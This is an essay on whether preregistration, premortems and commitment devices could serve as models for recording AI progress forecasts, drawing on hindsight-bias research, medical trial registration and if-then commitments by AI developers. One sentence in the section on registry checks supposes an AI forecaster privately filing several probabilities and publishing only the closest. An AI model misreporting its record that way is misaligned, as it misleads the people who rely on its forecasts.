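# Preregistration, premortems and commitment devices as models for recording AI forecasts

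## What is fixed in advance, and what it is meant to prevent

Preregistration means filing a study's hypotheses, outcome measures or analysis plan, with a date, before anyone knows the results. Medical researchers adopted it widely in the 2000s and psychologists in the 2010s. Planners and policymakers have related practices. In a premortem, a team assumes that its plan has failed and writes down why. With a commitment device, people set themselves a penalty for later abandoning a choice they make now. All three are done before the outcome is known, when nobody can yet adjust a belief, plan or promise to fit it. People who forecast AI progress have a similar need, and some now file dated predictions. It is still unclear how well the older practices work in their own fields and which of their features would help with AI forecasts.

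On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The model needed 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026). A mathematician who reads the news that evening might tell a colleague that she had expected it. She may have, but if she published no forecast and kept no diary, and the colleague cannot remember the subject coming up, then nobody, including her, can check the claim.

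It is also unclear what she is claiming. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Lausanne, said of the problem that "Everyone agreed that this would be the next one that got solved". His remark is about the order in which seven problems would be solved. Someone could hold that view for years without expecting a machine to supply the proof, let alone in 2026. If the imagined mathematician held it too, she could easily remember it after the news as a forecast about AI. More generally, Epoch AI complains in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* that papers on AI keep opening with the remark that progress has been fast, but few people say how fast, or whether anyone predicted it.

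### Hindsight bias

People who know an outcome tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. The classic demonstration is psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), which reports three experiments he ran on Israeli students.

In the first experiment, each student read a passage of about 150 words on an event obscure enough that they would not know how it ended. One passage described the war that the British in India began against the Gurkhas of Nepal in November 1814. It included facts that favoured each side. For instance, the Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they fought bravely and the mountains suited their raids. The four possible outcomes were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. Fischhoff randomly assigned the students to five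 groups. One group read only the passage. For each of the other four, the passage ended with a sentence reporting a different one of the outcomes as what had really happened, so three of these groups received a false report. All the students then estimated the probability of each outcome based on the passage, with the four estimates adding up to 100%, and rated how much each fact in it had mattered.

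Students who had read no ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57.2%. False endings raised estimates too. Reading that the Gurkhas won raised the estimate for that outcome from 21.3% to 38.4%. Fischhoff ran the procedure six times, with four different events, which gave him 24 comparisons. In all 24, students who had read an outcome rated it more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The endings also affected how relevant students thought the facts in the passage were. On a seven-point scale, students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of British officers having "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.78, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11.

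None of this need be a mistake, because an outcome is evidence. Fischhoff grants that a judge who knew of four such wars, two of which the Gurkhas had won, could properly raise their chances on hearing that they had won another. His second experiment tested whether people could set the outcome aside. Eighty new students read passages with endings and were asked to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. If they could do this, their answers should have matched those of the first experiment's uninformed group. Instead they gave the reported outcome a higher probability in 13 of 16 comparisons, by 9.2 percentage points on average, which is hardly less than in the first experiment. Either they had not noticed how the ending affected their judgment or they could not undo the effect. The Gurkha war, which had shown a striking effect in the first experiment, showed a weak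 one here. The probability given to a British victory rose only from 29.4% to 29.8%, and two of the other three reported outcomes fell slightly. Fischhoff could find no reason for this except sampling error. In the third experiment, students guessed how other students who did not know the ending had answered, and they credited those students with foresight too.

Later researchers have mostly repeated the second experiment, and their results disagree. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the successful study, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Chen and colleagues ran what they call a very close replication with 890 participants. They found a mean effect of d = 0.60, a difference between groups of 0.6 of a standard deviation. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (2025), Seda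 and colleagues tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference; an exploratory analysis pooling all their comparisons gave d = 0.12. The other failure is Pinto (2024). The atlas quotes a sentence from Pinto that appears almost word for word in Seda and colleagues' abstract, so the two entries may well describe a single project. Even if they do, the estimates from two fairly large samples differ fivefold, which casts some doubt on an effect that textbooks treat as settled.

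But the students in these experiments had never made a forecast, so they had to imagine not knowing the outcome. The mathematician's situation is closer to a different design, in which people predict, learn the outcome and then try to recall what they predicted. Fischhoff also reports a study of this kind. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the USSR in 1972, people estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to remember their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

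More recent work with this design supports the same conclusion. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, 399 participants recalled how confident they had been before a task, and their memories had shifted towards their actual performance (d = 0.36). In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated an outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning it than they had before, the reverse of the usual bias. Yet their memory of what they had expected still shifted towards the outcome. So a person may sincerely call an event a surprise and still misremember her forecast as closer to what happened. This shift in memory is the part of hindsight bias that matters most for recorded forecasts, and the doubts about the 1975 vignettes do not directly apply to it.

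Fischhoff's own review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect. It is more hopeful about helping people reconstruct how things looked at the time, and a dated document is one obvious way to do that.

### Changing one's mind and changing the story

Suppose the mathematician did leave a record. In January 2026 she wrote that there was a 10% chance of an AI solving a Millennium Problem before the end of the year. In September she might say that she had put it at 10% and that the result has led her to expect more such proofs. This is an honest change of mind, with no error for the record to expose. If she instead says, and believes, that she had thought the chances about even, she is misremembering. Or she might remember the 10% but explain that by "an AI" she had meant one working without any human help, so events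 have not tested her forecast. If she never meant that in January, she is deliberately re-describing what she wrote.

A record is meant to expose when a forecaster misremembers or re-describes her forecast. Both are forms of post hoc rationalization, in which someone explains a result so that it appears to fit what she believed before. Honest revision needs protection, since a forecaster who loses face every time she updates will stop updating or stop writing things down. Learning and misremembering tend to occur together. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur, 2023) reports that people who learned the true values of things they had estimated both misremembered their old estimates and made better new ones. It is therefore sensible to leave the old entry unchanged and let the forecaster add a new one with a new date.

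A date alone does little to prevent re-description, because the problem is in the wording. *The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2018), the standard defence of preregistration in psychology, gives the example of a researcher who predicts that a treatment will "improve health", measures five health outcomes, finds that one of them improved, and decides that this was the one that mattered. The recorded prediction didn't rule this out because it didn't specify which outcome would count. If the treatment does nothing, and each outcome independently has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one of the five looks like a success is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Nosek and colleagues stress that people in this position may sincerely believe that they predicted what they found.

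### Four jobs

The practices people propose to copy for AI serve different purposes, and arguments about whether "preregistration works" are often about two of them at once.

The most modest purpose of preregistration is to keep a record. A researcher posts a plan to an independent registry, which preserves it and lets others find it, sometimes after an embargo. The equivalent for a forecast is a dated probability stored where its author cannot quietly edit it. This settles disputes about what someone wrote. It may not change what the author later remembers, since Mark Rubin quotes a 2026 study by Blank and colleagues that found no such link.

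Limiting researchers' later choices requires recording more in advance. Clinical researchers name a primary outcome, the one measure by which their trial will be judged. If they later report a different main outcome, this is called outcome switching. A pre-analysis plan is more detailed than a basic registration and specifies how the researchers will analyse their data, including which observations they will drop and which other variables they will adjust for. In a Registered Report, a journal reviews the plan and accepts the article in principle before the results exist, which also keeps the journal from favouring exciting findings.

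Preregistered plans do not have to be rigid. Nosek and colleagues imagine a researcher who plans to observe 100 infants but can recruit only 60, some of whom fall asleep, which her plan didn't cover. She reports what she changed and why, so readers can judge how much the changes weaken her findings. They also describe branching plans, which state in advance which test to use if the data have a certain shape. But a researcher could register a plan to try one exclusion rule after another until a result is statistically significant. Anyone who read the plan would notice this, but the result would still be worthless because the plan discloses the researcher's choices without usefully limiting them.

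For forecasts, the limit comes from a resolution rule, which sets out in writing how a forecast will be judged right or wrong and by whom. The mathematician's 10% forecast needed a rule for whether a proof counts when the company announces it, when specialists accept it, or when the prize is paid. By September 22, the mathematicians who had spoken to NPR believed the proof was correct but could learn little from it, so a rule based on human understanding would have led to a different result from one based only on validity. Forecasts about measured abilities also need a resolution rule. A common measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI model completes half the time. A forecast of it means little until someone names the set of tasks and the tester.

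With the rule in place, we can give the forecast a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. The mathematician's 10% forecast scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. She remembers giving even odds, which would have scored 0.25, so her mistake, even if innocent, makes a bad forecast look middling.

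Some practices, most clearly the premortem, exist mainly to prompt thought beforehand. A team may keep its list of imagined failures as a record, but it runs the exercise to notice weaknesses while it can still change the plan. Drafting a pre-analysis plan or a resolution rule can also prompt thought as a side benefit, since it is hard to write down what would count as being wrong without thinking about it.

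Commitment devices serve a different purpose, which is to bind later action. A saver uses one by putting money into an account that charges a penalty for early withdrawal. AI developers make similar promises in if-then commitments, in which a developer undertakes to take a stated measure if its models reach a stated capability. Whether such a promise counts as a commitment device depends on what the developer would lose by breaking it. A forecaster should feel free to abandon an old probability when the evidence changes, but a binding threshold is meant to be hard to abandon, because a developer has most to gain from deciding that the threshold was in the wrong place when it reaches it.

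### How registration spread

Registration began as record-keeping, and the stricter uses came later. A 1997 law required the United States government to set up a public registry of trials of drugs for serious or life-threatening conditions, and the National Institutes of Health opened ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include the editors of *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that its journals would consider a trial only if the investigators had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The rule applied to trials that began enrolment after July 1, 2005, and trials already under way had until September 13 of that year to register. Psychology followed after 2011, when a leading journal published experiments that claimed to show precognition, and a widely read paper by Simmons,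 Nelson and Simonsohn showed how easily flexible analysis produces false findings. Within a few years psychologists could file their plans on the Open Science Framework, a free public site, and in 2013 the journal *Cortex* began to offer Registered Reports. The medical editors had mainly wanted to stop sponsors from hiding unwelcome trials, but the psychologists were more worried about what researchers did with data they already had, so they put more effort into the analysis plan.

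## Four views on what AI forecasting should copy

Supporters of registration would have AI forecasters file predictions much as researchers file studies. Some of them would add that filing is worth little unless an outsider checks the result. Critics doubt that a dated record improves anything important. A fourth view favors recording fewer beliefs and asking AI developers to promise actions instead. Most of these arguments come from debates about psychology and medicine, so they need some adapting before they apply to AI forecasts.

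### Register forecasts as researchers register studies

Nosek and colleagues base their case on the difference between prediction and what they call postdiction. A researcher making a prediction states an idea and then collects data that could show it to be wrong, while one making a postdiction already has the data and looks for an idea that explains them. They value both, since many discoveries start with a result nobody expected. They object when researchers present postdictions as predictions, often without realising it, because the usual statistical tests assume a prediction. A result with p < 0.05 would turn up less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect, but it is much less informative if the researcher ran twenty tests and reported the best than if she ran only one.

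In the earlier example, a useless treatment tested on five health outcomes had about a 23% chance of at least one false positive. With ten independent outcomes, each tested at the 5% level, the chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. One standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the ten outcomes has to pass at 0.5%, and the chance of any false positive falls to just under 5%. But a reader can apply the correction only if she knows there were ten tests. In *Preregistration Is Hard, And Worthwhile*, Nosek, Beck and colleagues say that one of the main benefits of registering a plan is that it shows how many tests the researchers ran.

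Public commentary on AI has the same weakness. Suppose a commentator makes ten predictions a year, such as "agents will begin to change office work" or "a leading lab will have a serious scare", and each has a 30% chance of matching the news closely enough to quote later. If the ten are independent, he has a 97% chance of at least one hit and a 62% chance of three or more. Readers who see three hits and none of the misses will think he has foresight. The 30% is invented, but vague predictions can easily succeed that often, because he decides afterwards what counts as a match. Real predictions about AI are also unlikely to be independent. If all ten assume rapid progress, most will come true in a fast year, and he can present one correct judgment as several.

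*Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, criticised the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky for implying that he had a good forecasting record. Commenters revisited an old debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson to see who had done better. Zack Davis pointed out that Hanson had expected AI to make use of CYC, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, well before it could make use of ordinary human writing. Language models seem to have refuted that. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave Yudkowsky credit on some points but thought that, with AI projects now costing billions of dollars, he looked worse on the central question of whether a small group could quickly take over the world with AI. Davis warned that this exercise is no track record, because he thought deciding afterwards whose views were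 "less surprised" by events was hardly more difficult than rationalising the views in the first place.

Nosek and colleagues describe a better way to settle such arguments. Two researchers with rival theories agree on one study and one analysis plan, and each registers a prediction. People who disagree about AI could similarly agree on a question and a rule for resolving it, then each record their own probability.

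They would also have to keep every entry visible. Nosek and colleagues imagine a lab that registers all its experiments and gets a positive result about once in 20 tries. Those results may all be luck even though each experiment followed its plan, and readers can tell only if the lab reports the other 19. A forecaster who files every forecast but talks only about her hits gives the same false impression as the commentator, although in her case people can look up the misses.

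Extending preregistration from studies to forecasts is an inference that even its proponents in AI research have not made. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, want AI conferences and journals to require preregistration so that policymakers can tell solid findings from noise. They report that yearly papers in information and computer science grew by 72% between 2019 and 2024, against 20% in psychology, and they worry that companies can exploit the confusion to shape regulation. Their proposal covers experiments on AI systems, not predictions of AI progress. Some of their evidence also supports other remedies. Their main example from economics is a 2010 paper on public debt, which governments used to justify austerity. Researchers who tried to replicate it found missing data and calculation errors, which preregistration would not have prevented.

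*The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses*, a reply to Nosek and colleagues, separates registering a directional prediction, which shows how a researcher arrived at a hypothesis, from registering an analysis plan, which shows how she produced the evidence. In AI forecasting, a dated probability corresponds to the prediction and a resolution rule to the analysis plan, and a forecaster should file both.

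Supporters of registration think people can start before they get all this right. Nosek, Beck and colleagues call preregistration "a plan, not a prison" and tell researchers to expect their first plans to be poor. On this view, a clumsy public forecast is better than none because anyone can look it up if it later matters, and requiring outside checks would put off many people who might have written one. However, Nosek and colleagues admitted in 2018 that the evidence that preregistration improves reproducibility was mostly correlational.

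### Register them, and have an outsider check

Nosek and colleagues also say that registration loses its benefits when researchers do not follow their plans. Other writers think this happens too often for an honour system to work. Gray, Bressington and colleagues (2023), in *Why Pre-Registration of Research Must Be Taken More Seriously*, complain that clinical researchers "fiddle" their predictions, even in nursing, which has ranked as the most ethical profession for 21 years in a row. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, compared preregistered psychology studies with similar unregistered ones and did not find a lower share of positive results in the preregistered group.

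In Registered Reports, reviewers compare the finished article with the plan they approved. A registry can automate some of this checking. Nosek and colleagues worried that AsPredicted, a site where researchers fill in a short form about a planned study, lets users keep their forms private forever and so reveal only those that turned out well. An AI forecaster could do this by privately filing forecasts of 10%, 50% and 90% for the same event and publishing whichever came closest. A post on Data Colada, a blog about research methods, describes some of the site's defences. Nobody can change an entry after filing it, software flags entries that are too similar, and the site bundles similar studies filed within days of each other, linking each entry to the rest. Anyone who saw the forecaster's 90% entry would then find the other two.

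A forecast also has to be definite enough to check. In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* (2026), the philosopher Mariusz Maziarz quotes a standard from Wicherts and colleagues: an ideal preregistration is specific (it describes every step), precise (each step can be read only one way) and exhaustive (it rules out any other steps). Suppose a forecaster writes that an AI model will reach a 50% time horizon of 100 hours by the end of 2027. Her forecast is precise once she names the tasks and the tester, but it isn't exhaustive until she says what happens if the tester stops publishing figures. According to the Data Colada post, however, a preregistration should contain only what helps readers separate planned analyses from unplanned ones. Busy readers may be more likely to compare a shorter document with the result.

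Checking cannot catch a choice that nobody noticed. Maziarz cites work by Van Drimmelen and colleagues, who watched medical researchers run a registered trial in the Netherlands. The researchers made some decisions without considering any alternative, so they could not have put those decisions in the plan, and someone comparing the plan with the article would have seen nothing wrong. Similarly, someone who forecast in 2022 what "a model" would do may never have wondered whether a large group of cooperating models counts as one.

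People who want checks answer the "plan, not a prison" argument by saying that an unchecked record can do harm, because readers give the author credit for filing it even though nobody has compared it with what happened. None of the sources just discussed proposes checks for AI forecasts, so applying this argument to them is also an inference, but checking should be easier for forecasts than in science. An auditor of a trial has to compare a long protocol with a long article, while an auditor of a forecast compares a sentence or two with an event. Forecasting platforms already have someone other than the forecaster do this.

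### Do not rely on a dated record

The best-known attack on preregistration is *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* by Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020), which first circulated as "Preregistration is redundant, at best". They ask the reader to imagine someone who makes a random prediction about an experiment and happens to be right. Nobody would trust her next prediction, and having registered the first should not change that. They argue that what matters is the quality of the theory and how closely the statistical test fits it. They grant that registration may make people think harder, but they see no reason why the extra thinking should be better, since writing down a plan does not teach anyone how to improve a theory. They would also take seriously an explanation devised after the event, provided that researchers then test it as rigorously as any other.

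A supporter of preregistration replied to the paper sentence by sentence in Bayesian Spectacles' *A Breakdown of "Preregistration is Redundant, at Best"*. He agrees with ten of its points, including that preregistration does not make up for a weak theory. But he says the main purpose of preregistration is to stop researchers from unconsciously biasing results towards their favourite hypothesis. He argues that a strong theory could prevent this only if it left researchers no choice about how to test it, and he challenges the critics to name one such theory in psychology. He adds that even astrophysicists, whose theories are far stronger, often hide the real data from themselves until they have settled on an analysis.

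On this point AI forecasting is closer to psychology than to astrophysics, because someone who believes that AI progress is exponential still has to choose a benchmark, a starting date and a curve. The possibility of a lucky guess is also a good reason not to admire someone for a single forecast. It matters less for a long record, because a person who guesses at random will score badly over a hundred questions. A forecaster can also be useful without any theory of AI if the events she gives a 20% chance happen about a fifth of the time.

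Much of the case for preregistration rests on the distinction between confirmatory analyses, which test a hypothesis, and exploratory analyses, which look for new hypotheses. Rubin (2025) attacks this distinction, noting that it has no agreed formal definition in statistics or the philosophy of science. In an earlier paper, which Maziarz summarises, he argued that readers do not need to know whether researchers made their choices before or after seeing the data, as long as the researchers demonstrate their integrity in other ways. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* similarly concludes that valid statistical inference does not require preregistration.

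These objections are stronger for studies than for forecasts. If a study's data are available, a sceptic can rerun the analysis with different choices and see whether the finding survives, whatever order the researchers worked in. A forecast can't be checked this way, because someone who says she expected an event is claiming that she did so before it happened, and only evidence from before the event can support that. It is also usually easy to tell whether a forecast came before the event, even if philosophers cannot agree on what makes an analysis exploratory.

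The psychologist Daniël Lakens defends registration in a way that depends less on these distinctions. According to Maziarz, Lakens thinks researchers can prevent bias by other means, but registration lets other people judge how severe a test was. A severe test is one that a wrong prediction would probably fail. "AI will get better at coding next year" is almost certain to pass, so we learn little when it does. A forecast that names a score on a particular test by a particular month could easily have failed, and an outsider with a dated copy can see that. This is consistent with what Szollosi and colleagues say about the lucky guess, since its author may have no idea why it passed a severe test.

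Rubin answers that registration helps people judge severity only if researchers may not depart from their plans. Lakens allows some departures, for instance when an unforeseen event or a mistake in the plan would otherwise make the conclusions less valid. The same problem will arise for AI forecasts whenever someone revises a benchmark. Suppose a forecaster predicts a score of at least 80%, the testers then remove faulty problems, and the best model gets 77% on the old version and 83% on the new. The new version measures ability better, but if the forecaster or a friendly judge can pick the version after seeing both scores, the forecaster has two chances to be right. A resolution rule that specifies which version counts would remove that choice, but only for revisions that somebody foresaw.

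Maziarz grants more to registration than the other critics do, but he expects it to fail even if every researcher writes a perfect plan and follows it. Journals would still reward novel results, and small changes in a study's design can change its findings, so researchers have a motive to register whichever design seems likely to produce something new. He calls this "pre-hacking". A drug company, for example, can openly register a trial that enrols only the patients most likely to benefit. False findings can also accumulate without anyone acting strategically. If 20 teams honestly test an ineffective treatment at the 5% significance level, we should expect one of them to report an effect. Readers can search the registry for the other 19, but Maziarz argues that differences between the teams' designs will produce false positives more than 5% of the time.

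He is writing about science, but a crowd of forecasters is in much the same position as his 20 teams. Suppose 200 people each file one bold, independent forecast about AI, and each forecast has a 1% chance of coming true. The chance that at least one comes true is 87%, and whoever filed it will have an authentic, dated record to show journalists. That person will have done nothing wrong, and an audit of the entry would find no fault, so a registry helps only if readers ask how many other people filed forecasts.

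### Why AI is a hard subject for forecasters

In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere explains why recorded forecasts may work less well for AI than for other subjects. Unlike the critics of preregistration, he writes specifically about AI, and several of his points would apply even if every forecaster were honest and careful.

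Many important questions take years to resolve, so forecasters get little practice on them. Habits that work well on short questions, such as predicting no change, may also mislead them on long ones. Sempere gives the example of a catastrophe that has a 2% chance of happening each year. Until it happens, a forecaster who says 0% has a better record than one who correctly says 2%. If it happens once in 50 years, the forecaster who said 2% ends with a total Brier score of about 0.98, only slightly better than the 1.00 of the one who said 0%.

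Sempere's evidence on long-range forecasts is thin and mixed. He quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that experts' accuracy on political questions fell towards chance about five years out. But in a later study, experts who forecast slow-moving features of world politics up to 25 years ahead had a Brier score of 0.07, which Sempere says "isn't terrible". That score may not be impressive, because someone who always gives a probability of zero to an event that happens in 7% of cases would also score 0.07.

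Forecasting questions are also hard to word precisely. Sempere's colleague Misha Yagudin knew of at least five ways to turn "human-level AGI" into a resolvable question. Quantities that seem technical are not much easier to define. Anyone forecasting the price of computing has to specify how precise the calculations are, and what counts as a price when a chip maker invests in an AI company that then uses the money to buy the investor's chips. One remedy is to ask several overlapping questions and combine them into an index, but this costs more and bores the forecasters.

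There may be nobody left to score forecasts on the gravest questions. If AI permanently disempowers humanity, the people who predicted it will get no credit. If a forecast of disaster leads people to prevent the disaster, the forecaster will look wrong even though her forecast was useful. Forecasters also sometimes fail to consider the outcome that actually happens. Sempere says that most observers failed to predict the rise of large language models, and a scoring rule cannot reward someone for an outcome that nobody thought to ask about.

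He still concludes that forecasting "does OK" compared with other ways people try to understand where AI is going, such as books, think-tank reports and online argument. Some of his worries have also eased since 2023. There are now a number of AI questions that resolve within a year (Epoch AI scored forecasts for 2025, for example), so forecasters can get feedback faster than he feared, although these short-term questions do little to address his point about disasters.

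### Commit to actions instead of beliefs

Sempere also complains that AI forecasts rarely help anyone make a decision. Knowing how often new companies succeed, for example, might change someone's mind about starting one. The forecasting platform Metaculus asked how many papers on language processing would appear by 2030 and what share of American GDP would come from software and information services, but it is hard to say who would act differently after learning the answers.

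In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, a former head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argues that AI developers should commit to taking specific actions if their models gain certain capabilities. In one of his examples, a developer has a model that could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The developer would have to make sure that consumers cannot easily get that help from the model. If the protections were not ready, it would have to delay releasing the model, or even delay developing it further.

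This approach lets people who expect such a model next year and people who expect it in 2050 support the same commitment. If the capability never arrives, developers give up little by keeping the promise. The commitment also gives them a reason to build tests and protections before they need them. Karnofsky's argument is already about AI, so nobody has to adapt it from another field.

Advocates of commitments can point out to people who would rather record forecasts that a company may predict a danger very accurately and do nothing about it. They can also reply to critics of preregistration that a commitment requires no theory of AI progress, only a way to tell when a model has reached the threshold.

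But Sempere's problem with words applies here too, because somebody has to decide who counts as a novice and how much the model must add to what the novice could find in a library. Commitments also can't fully replace forecasts. If a protection takes 18 months to build, a developer that waits for the threshold before starting will either release the model unprotected or pause for 18 months. To avoid both, it has to forecast the capability at least 18 months ahead. Karnofsky's proposal also works only if the developer keeps its word when its model reaches the threshold. Maziarz's worry about incentives applies with more force to a developer, because it may have a valuable product waiting at that point.

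### Where the disagreement is factual

Some of these disputes are about what forecasts are for, and no study will settle them. Others are factual, and the most important of these is whether registration changes what people report when nobody enforces it. If medical researchers largely stopped switching outcomes once registries opened, a simple public record may be enough for AI forecasts too. If they stopped only when editors or outsiders compared articles with plans, forecasters also need someone to compare their reports with what they registered. If registered studies remain as flattering to their authors as unregistered ones even under scrutiny, Szollosi and Maziarz have the stronger argument.

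Recording a forecast may also affect the forecaster. Supporters hope that committing to a number will make her more willing to admit a mistake, but defending it in public might equally make her more attached to it. Szollosi and colleagues doubt that writing a plan improves anyone's thinking, which experiments could also test.

For AI in particular, we need to know how often forecasters and judges dispute what a question meant. Better drafting can reduce the problem Sempere sees with language if careful wording usually stays clear until the question resolves. But if benchmarks change or disappear too quickly for that, people will argue about who was right even when the record is honest and well kept. The case for if-then commitments depends instead on whether developers keep their promises once a model reaches the threshold and doing so has become burdensome.

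## Did trial registration change what medical trials report?

Medicine has the longest experience with public registration, and from 2005 its leading journals required trials to be registered as a condition of publication. If a dated public record is enough to stop people changing their account of what they set out to do, medical trials published since then should match their registered plans.

### What a registry entry fixes

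Investigators fill in an online form, usually for free, on ClinicalTrials.gov or a similar site. They enter the trial's purpose, design, eligibility criteria, and primary and secondary outcomes. A usable primary outcome includes a measure and a time, such as death from any cause within 30 days. The registry dates the entry. Investigators can edit it, but registries that meet the World Health Organization's standards must save a history of the changes, as Jones, Keil and colleagues (2015) note in *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*. Readers can therefore look up the outcome listed on the day the first patient enrolled.

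A registry entry's history matters because investigators, like psychologists with a preregistered plan, may depart from the entry if they say so. CONSORT, a set of trial-reporting guidelines, asks authors to report every outcome they specified in advance and to declare and explain any change made after the trial began. Suppose one team registers walking speed at six months but switches to a telephone questionnaire before seeing any results, because many patients cannot travel to the clinic. Another team registers the same outcome but collects both measures, looks at the results and reports only the questionnaire because its result is better. Unless the teams disclose the change, their articles will look alike, and only the registry entries will show that the outcome is not the original one.

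The choice of outcome can decide whether a treatment appears to work. Prieto, Ucci and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, describe a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of bleeding. The odds ratio, which is 1 when two groups do equally well, ranged from 0.23 to 0.94, and the p-value from less than 0.001 to 0.89. The original investigators could therefore have reported either a large effect or almost none from the same data, although nobody showed that they had picked a favourable definition.

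### Heart trials before and after 2000

The most striking evidence that registration changed what trials report comes from Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*. They looked for every large trial of a drug or dietary supplement for cardiovascular disease funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government funder, between 1970 and 2012. They included only trials with direct costs above $500,000 a year, because investigators publish nearly all trials of that size and few unpublished failures would distort the count. That left 55 trials. Kaplan and Irvin recalculated each result in the same way and classed it as a benefit, a harm or null, meaning the data were compatible with no difference between the groups.

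| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on primary outcome | 17 | 2 |
| Null result | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| Compared treatment with placebo | 18 | 16 |
| Named a primary outcome in the article | 23 | 25 |
| Included a diagram accounting for participants | 5 | 14 |

Of the 30 earlier trials, 57% showed a benefit, compared with 8% (two) of the 25 later ones. One of those two was PREVENT, a trial on recurrent blood clots that its investigators stopped early because the treatment was working. All the later trials were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before their results were published, and none of the earlier ones were.

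Kaplan and Irvin suspect that the earlier investigators measured many things and featured whichever came out best. They point out that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to present those measures as the main result, they could have claimed success in 12 to 14 trials (48% to 56%), depending on how many of the two trials that succeeded on their primary outcome are among the 12. That is very close to the earlier rate. However, this shows only what the later investigators could have done. Without registry entries from the time, Kaplan and Irvin could not tell whether the outcomes in the earlier articles were the ones the investigators had started with.

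Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. About the same proportion of earlier and later trials used a placebo, so the later treatments did not face tougher comparisons. Industry money was common in the later trials, but it would be expected to produce more positive results, not fewer. Better-run trials should also detect real benefits more easily. Kaplan and Irvin found it harder to rule out that ordinary heart care had improved so much that a new treatment could add little to it. NHLBI was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. They concluded that their design cannot establish that registration caused the change.

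The trials' dates are a further reason for doubt. Kaplan and Irvin's tables list 18 of the 25 later trials as starting before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov opened, including the three parts of ALLHAT, a large trial of blood pressure and cholesterol drugs that dates from 1993. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its entry appeared before its results did, which could be years after the investigators had designed it and begun collecting data. An entry made that late might still prevent a last-minute switch, but it could not have influenced the original plan, and a large government trial would normally have had a written protocol by then.

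The trials also came to measure different things. In a rough sort of the same tables, 16 of the 30 earlier trials used a bodily measurement such as blood pressure or artery width as their primary outcome, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. The rest mostly counted events such as deaths and heart attacks. This shift accounts for very little of the fall in successful trials, though it could have produced more null results without any change in honesty, since it may be easier to lower someone's blood pressure than to prevent a death. Among the earlier trials, 10 of the 16 that used bodily measurements found a benefit, as did 7 of the 14 that counted events. At those rates, the later mix of outcomes would have yielded about 13 successes, but only 2 of the later trials found a benefit.

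So something large changed around 2000. But because every later trial was registered and no earlier trial was, we can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. To do that, we need to compare registered and unregistered trials from the same years.

### Registered and unregistered trials from the same years

*Association between trial registration and positive study findings* (Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues, 2017) examined 1,122 randomised trials published in December 2012 across all areas of medicine. Of the 593 registered trials, 52.1% reported a positive result, compared with 60.9% of the unregistered trials. After adjusting for size, funding and several features of design, the paper estimated that registered trials were 0.87 times as likely as unregistered ones to report a positive result (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.98).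 This difference is small compared with the fall from 57% to 8%.

Registration may not be responsible even for that. Odutayo and colleagues compared trials registered by the end of their first month with trials registered later, and found almost no difference in how often they reported positive results. Compared with unregistered trials, the ratio was 0.87 for early registration and 0.88 for late. If committing in advance kept investigators honest, the early group should have had fewer positive results, since some late registrants could have seen data before they wrote their entries. It is more likely that people who register at any stage run a different kind of trial. The registered trials had a median of 105 participants, compared with 66 for unregistered trials, and more of them described how they had randomised patients. Statistical adjustment can allow for recorded differences like these,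 but not for how careful investigators are in general.

Odutayo and colleagues judged each trial by the primary outcome named in its article. If investigators had registered one outcome and reported another that looked better, the trial counted as both registered and positive. Their figures therefore reflect registration as researchers practised it, including this switching, and don't measure what would happen if all investigators reported the outcome they had registered.

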